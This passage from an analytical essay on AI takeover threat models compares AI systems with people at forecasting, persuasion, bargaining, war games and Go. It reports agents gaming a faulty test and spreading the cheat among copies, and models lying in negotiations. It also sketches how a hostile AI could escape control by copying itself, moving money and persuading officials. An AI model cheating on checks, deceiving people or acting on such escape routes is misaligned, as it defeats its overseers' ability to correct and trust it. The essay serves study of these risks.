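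The habit of cheating also faded when the setting changed. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again later in the same conversation, but most of that effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A long takeover attempt would need copies to pass on their purpose through this kind of handoff.

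Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a successful cheat. Warnings from honest agents also worked, but less well once the record marked the cheat as accepted. Among agents given the same warning, 20 per cent cheated before that point and 82 per cent cheated after it. A conspiracy among AI systems would have to succeed even when some members behave honestly and tell others to do the same.

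These results show that finding the same bad behaviour in a thousand agents is poor evidence that the agents are working together. But they cover only one kind of programming task, and nobody asked the agents to conspire, so the results don't rule out shared plans among AI systems with a common long-term goal.

### Losing influence without an opponent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human institutions could also lose control of the future through steady improvements in AI, "without any coordinated power-seeking". Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

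If AI systems did most of the work, less of this money would reach households. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that required human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Companies that relied on AI could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to reverse the change.

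People can also lose influence without being outwitted. Suppose there are five shipping companies. Any company that lets AI make its decisions gains 3, but each such choice lowers the payoff of all five by 1 because people lose influence over the industry. Whatever the others do, a company is 2 better off if it hands over its decisions. When all five do so, each gains 3 and loses 5, ending up 2 worse off. Like the board members who accepted the AI's offer, each company makes a rational choice that leaves them all worse off, but here the incentive comes from competition, so there is no briber to catch.

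This is not a takeover as defined in the first section, because no AI system acts against the institutions' will. But the loss could be just as permanent, and it could happen without any AI having ideal agency or a plan. Many defences against a strategic opponent, such as choosing inspection sites at random or making ballots secret, would not help. A government would need something closer to the board's binding pact, such as a law requiring every company to keep people in charge of certain decisions. Companies in other countries might ignore that law, so governments would also need a binding pact with each other.

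Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives that might turn out to be weaker than they expect. People could keep much of their income through shares, benefits or taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but argue that people could remain comfortable while losing their say over what the economy produces. They also assume that AI will outcompete people in almost every role. If customers and voters kept insisting on human judgement in important positions, institutions would still depend on people.

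A gradual loss of influence could also make a deliberate takeover easier. In the ratio formula with r = 1, an AI with 10 units of resources and a strategic edge of 2 has a 17 per cent chance against a government with 100. If the government had already handed 40 of its units to systems that sided with the AI, the AI would have 50 units against 60, and its chance would rise to 62.5 per cent. But those systems might not side with the AI. A port's scheduling system and a bank's lending system have different owners and different instructions, and the three copies fought over one program despite having more in common.

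## How AI systems have fared against people and organisations

The AI's strategic edge in the contest formulas was an illustrative number. Competitions between AI systems and people give a rough idea of the edge's real size, which varies widely from one skill to another.

### Forecasting against professionals

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

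The forecasting website Metaculus runs the most direct test. Each season, AI forecasting bots answer several hundred questions about the near future, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same ones. In early 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus then compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. On a question with two possible outcomes, the bots' score is

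100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that actually happened. If the professionals gave it 60 per cent and the bots gave it 49 per cent, the bots lose about 20 points.

| Season | Professionals' average lead per question |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
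| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

A lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to assigning the correct outcome a probability of 60 per cent rather than 59.84 per cent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculated that if the two teams were equally skilled, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so anyone relying on AI forecasts would need to know which bots to trust.

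AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that they took the top two places in September 2026, and that no AI had won before. But the Cup is a less rigorous test. Bots cannot win prizes in it, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026), and many of the human entrants answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. The September winners beat even the most diligent people, but a ranking based on total points still rewards answering many questions as well as good judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting AI, compares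 such tournaments to exhibition matches.

A third comparison is with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters had last made predictions for this benchmark in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on newer questions.

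Many of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none clearly beat it, including the best AI system and the superforecasters. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to the market will change its forecast whenever the price moves, even when the news behind the move means little. In a takeover attempt, neither side would have a market price to copy.

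*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have proved wrong or soon will. For forecasting this is premature, because AI has roughly matched human forecasters but not beaten them, though their lead fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year and doesn't look safe. The AI's strength may also lie more in effort than in insight. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and watched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A government could buy the same effort. A government that knew an AI was predicting its inspections would also try to make the predictions wrong, whereas Tesla doesn't set its deliveries to mislead forecasters.

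### Persuasion, fast and slow

AI has had a much clearer advantage in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The results below show how far each kind of persuader moved listeners, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

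| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

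The AI normally wrote about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and no longer did better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed their listeners' views more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

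An institution can therefore make an AI less persuasive by changing how the two communicate. If the shipping AI were trying to gain control of the port's cranes, it would do best in a live chat with a single official. It would be much less persuasive if the ministry accepted only a one-page submission and spent a week checking it. But the experiment limited length and speed together, so it's unclear which of the two a ministry should restrict.

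Most of the effect also wore off. Among listeners who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This fading matters a lot if an AI needs lasting public support, but not if it only needs to persuade an official to sign a contract the same day.

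In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by about 7 pence. Donating is technically acting against one's financial interest, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI would not be especially good at persuading people to do, but a few pence for a popular cause is a weak test of their prediction. An official asked to hand over the cranes would have far more to lose and would probably have colleagues arguing the other side, whereas these listeners heard only one persuader.

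Persuading someone does not require understanding them very well. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular policy out of three. The target knows only some of the facts and has its own priorities. If it learns everything, it chooses a policy the persuader doesn't want, so the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others.

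Moore and colleagues first had people and OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, try to persuade a program that responded only to facts bearing on its priorities. o3 excelled when it could see those priorities but did no better than chance when it had to discover them by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. When the targets were people, o3 beat the human persuaders, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see what the target knew and wanted. The researchers conclude that rhetoric can account for much of a persuader's success. Officials who have to justify each decision against written criteria would be a little more like the program than these human targets were, although newer models may be better at asking the right questions.

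### Bargaining with students and with other machines

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate with business school students who were finishing a semester-long negotiation course. The two sides exchanged messages for six rounds, each with private information about what it wanted, and fell back on an outside option if they reached no deal. Students completed 89 sessions selling a property to an AI buyer and 55 negotiating over a job offer. Zhu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students, despite their training and the coaching they received just before the job-offer sessions.

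They also had copies of the same model negotiate with each other over a different job offer, in which a good deal makes both sides better off. On a scale of joint gains, pairs of students averaged 0.87, pairs of GPT-5 averaged 0.96, and pairs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.80. Copies of some models can evidently find mutually useful trades better than people do, which would help an AI whose copies had to divide up scarce computing power. The models also lied often, at a rate of about 40 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 34 per cent for GPT-5.2. Lying carries little penalty in a one-off exercise, but a government that had been lied to would remember it at the next meeting.

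Other research has found that some models bargain poorly. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some models what the other side valued. The models understood this, but often made concessions without asking for anything valuable in return. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites work in which people exploited models through persistence, and in which models conceded where a person would have held out. An AI with this weakness might lose the gains of a clever plan to a stubborn negotiator.

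In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading language models played the same trading games in separate groups and made similar total gains. Specialised statistical programs did better than both, making aggressive offers that the other players frequently rejected. The people and the language models never faced each other, so the results don't show which would have won.

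The evidence is mixed on whether newer models bargain better. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that newer ones did not bargain better, and that models stuck to extreme positions however much power they had. Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment points the other way. In it, Claude models bought and sold goods for employees, with no human intervention once trading began. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part with $100 each, that stronger models got better prices, and that people with weaker models did not realise they were losing out. A government that sent a slightly inferior AI to negotiate might similarly accept a long series of bad terms without noticing.

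### Diplomacy, war games and crises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate and fight for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players need allies to do well, but nothing forces an ally to keep a promise.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta entered an AI called Cicero in 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate by text. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than once. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, organised about two dozen further games and found that Cicero won mainly through its tactics and struggled to persuade and deceive. Newer models write far better, but Diplomacy players might still be harder to persuade than Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners, because they know that the person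 writing to them wants to win. A government that already suspected an AI would likewise know that the AI wanted to win.

Meta's other program, Diplodocus, played Diplomacy without messages. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of the program had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. Diplodocus looked for strong moves, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. Without that penalty, a program that learns only by playing itself can become very good at playing in a way its human partners don't recognise. As with the guessing game, success depended on a good model of the other players rather than ideal play.

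Even so, Diplodocus broke habits that experienced players consider sensible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it abandoning areas that people would think vital to defend and pushing into more defensible ones it did not yet hold. One expert said that people get trained out of this as they gain experience. Governments have such conventions too, and an AI that recognised which ones were mistaken would gain an advantage without extra resources.

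More recent studies mostly match AI against AI. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), general chat models played the full game against six copies of a smaller model, and 6 to 14 per cent of their orders broke the rules. In *Age of LLM* (2026), Ricci ran 54 matches between 15 models in a war game where each side could see only part of the map. The models proposed many deals but almost never concluded one, and about 58 per cent of their illegal moves came from mistakes about the state of the game. A military staff would also make mistakes if it could see only part of the map, but none took part, so these results give only a rough idea of how AI commanders would compare with human ones.

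Researchers did compare models with national security experts in 2024, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of models in simulated nuclear crises. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, changed their behaviour with the wording of the scenario, and could not take proper account of differences between opponents. Greater aggression doesn't imply greater skill, and an AI that escalated too early would reveal its hostility while it was still weak. *AI Arms and Influence* also cites an analysis of almost 32,000 decisions in simpler games, in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile surroundings, with catastrophic results for themselves, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. A government that knew which model it faced could plan around such tendencies, though a new version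 might behave differently.

### Superhuman Go and its blind spot

Go provides the clearest example of an AI system that is much better than people but still far from ideal. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. KataGo, a later program, is stronger than any human professional. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, even though amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

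In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. A person would usually notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned this attack by studying the attacker's games and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

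KataGo fails Yudkowsky's test of efficiency because people can predict one of its mistakes. This hardly matters against opponents who don't know how to exploit the mistake, and KataGo beats them. Sohl-Dickstein's critics could fairly cite it as a system that outperforms people despite behaving somewhat incoherently. But someone who finds the right weakness can beat it almost every time, so a high average level of skill doesn't guarantee a win against a particular opponent.

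The attackers found this weakness by practising at length against a fixed copy of KataGo and using KataGo's assessments of positions. A government could do the same against a hostile AI if it were a commercial model and the government could obtain a copy. It would be much harder with a model the government had never seen, or with one that changed. An AI could also practise on a copy of the government's security software, which would probably be easier for it to copy than a fugitive AI would be for a government.

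The blind spot has been hard to repair. KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some of the defences worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. An AI that had lost once to a government's trick might therefore lose to a slightly different version. But each new attacker needed a lot of practice, whereas a government facing a takeover might get only a few attempts.

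### When speed decides a contest

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. In September 2025, Robert Claude, a major general in the US Space Force, described an exercise in which AI software and military planners worked on the same problems. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, and the people produced three in about sixteen minutes, but not all of the software's plans were workable. After a later exercise in the series, the Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the human teams' plans, which took 19 minutes on average. This comparison favours the software because it sets the best software against the average team. The exercises also assessed the plans without an enemy trying to defeat them.

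How much a faster decision helps depends on how long everything else takes. If deciding takes up a fraction f of the total time and an AI decides s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one step of a job is limited by the share of the total time that step takes. An AI that makes a decision in eight seconds instead of sixteen minutes is 120 times faster at that step. If a security team spends 90 per cent of its time deciding which logins to block, that speedup makes the whole job about nine times faster. But if a navy needs sixteen minutes to make a plan, six hours to get permission and two days to move its ships, planning takes up only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the AI speeds up the whole operation by only about 0.5 per cent.

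An AI like the shipping one would therefore gain more from its speed when escaping than when ruling. Copying itself to a new server, moving money and answering an investigator's email involve little except deciding and sending data, while running a port means waiting for ships to dock and for people to do as they're told.

Waiting for permission differs from physical delay because an institution can grant permission in advance. Banks, for example, block suspicious payments without holding a meeting first. The Wikimedia Foundation and the BBC also acted quickly in October 2026, after security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. PHP released fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and several organisations, including those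 two, temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but no one had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Institutions that are usually slow did well that week, but the circumstances were in some ways favourable. People who wanted to fix the flaws had found them first, and had AI tools of their own. Organisations could restrict their own websites without needing a court or cabinet to act, and a software fix is very easy to copy. The lack of reported mass attacks over five days also doesn't rule out quiet ones. The institutions weren't facing an AI pursuing its own aims, which could have kept the flaws secret and waited. Their ability to respond quickly to known dangers gives them little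 protection against dangers they haven't noticed.

### From a contest to a takeover

Contest organisers give the AI something it would otherwise have to obtain. Metaculus gives bots the questions, and Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI thousands of paid listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that logins and identity checks may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its intended audience. The shipping AI would first have to get a minister to talk to it, which might be harder than persuading the minister.

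The rules of these contests also protect the AI from its opponents' strongest options. A Diplomacy player who is losing to Cicero cannot switch it off, and Lee Sedol could not add a rule against AlphaGo's favourite openings. Governments can shut systems down and change the rules. For example, a ministry that keeps choosing the wrong one of two data centres to inspect can close both. But the rules usually stop the AI from cheating, too. Outside a tournament, it could read the professionals' forecasts before making its own, or bribe the person who scores them.

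Most of the successful systems were also specialists, such as KataGo, which plays only Go, and Cicero, which plays only Diplomacy. General models now forecast, negotiate and persuade, so one system could have several of these skills, but no contest has required a system to combine them over months while evading the police. The record may also understate what AI can do, because many of these experiments used models that are now one or two generations old, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released.

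People seldom had long to learn from their defeats. The debaters had eight hours of coaching, and the business students usually met an AI opponent once or twice. With more time, people can discover tactics like the ring in Go. AI systems are also starting to learn from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games of the same board game. A government that relied on adapting faster than its opponent would have less reason for confidence against these models than against earlier ones.

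The human side also rarely had AI tools during the contest. Forecasting is a partial exception, since de Neufville says the best human forecasters already use AI for research. The summer tie may therefore be better evidence of what AI adds to an expert than of how an expert would do alone. A ministry with good AI tools would probably do better than the unaided people in most of these experiments.

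Finally, nearly all the opponents were individuals or small groups. No one has tested an AI against a working ministry or army, which has rivalries and delays but also specialists, records and the power to give orders. An AI that is more persuasive than any single official may still fail if a decision needs several officials' signatures and one of them refuses to meet it, or it may succeed by finding an official who can act alone.
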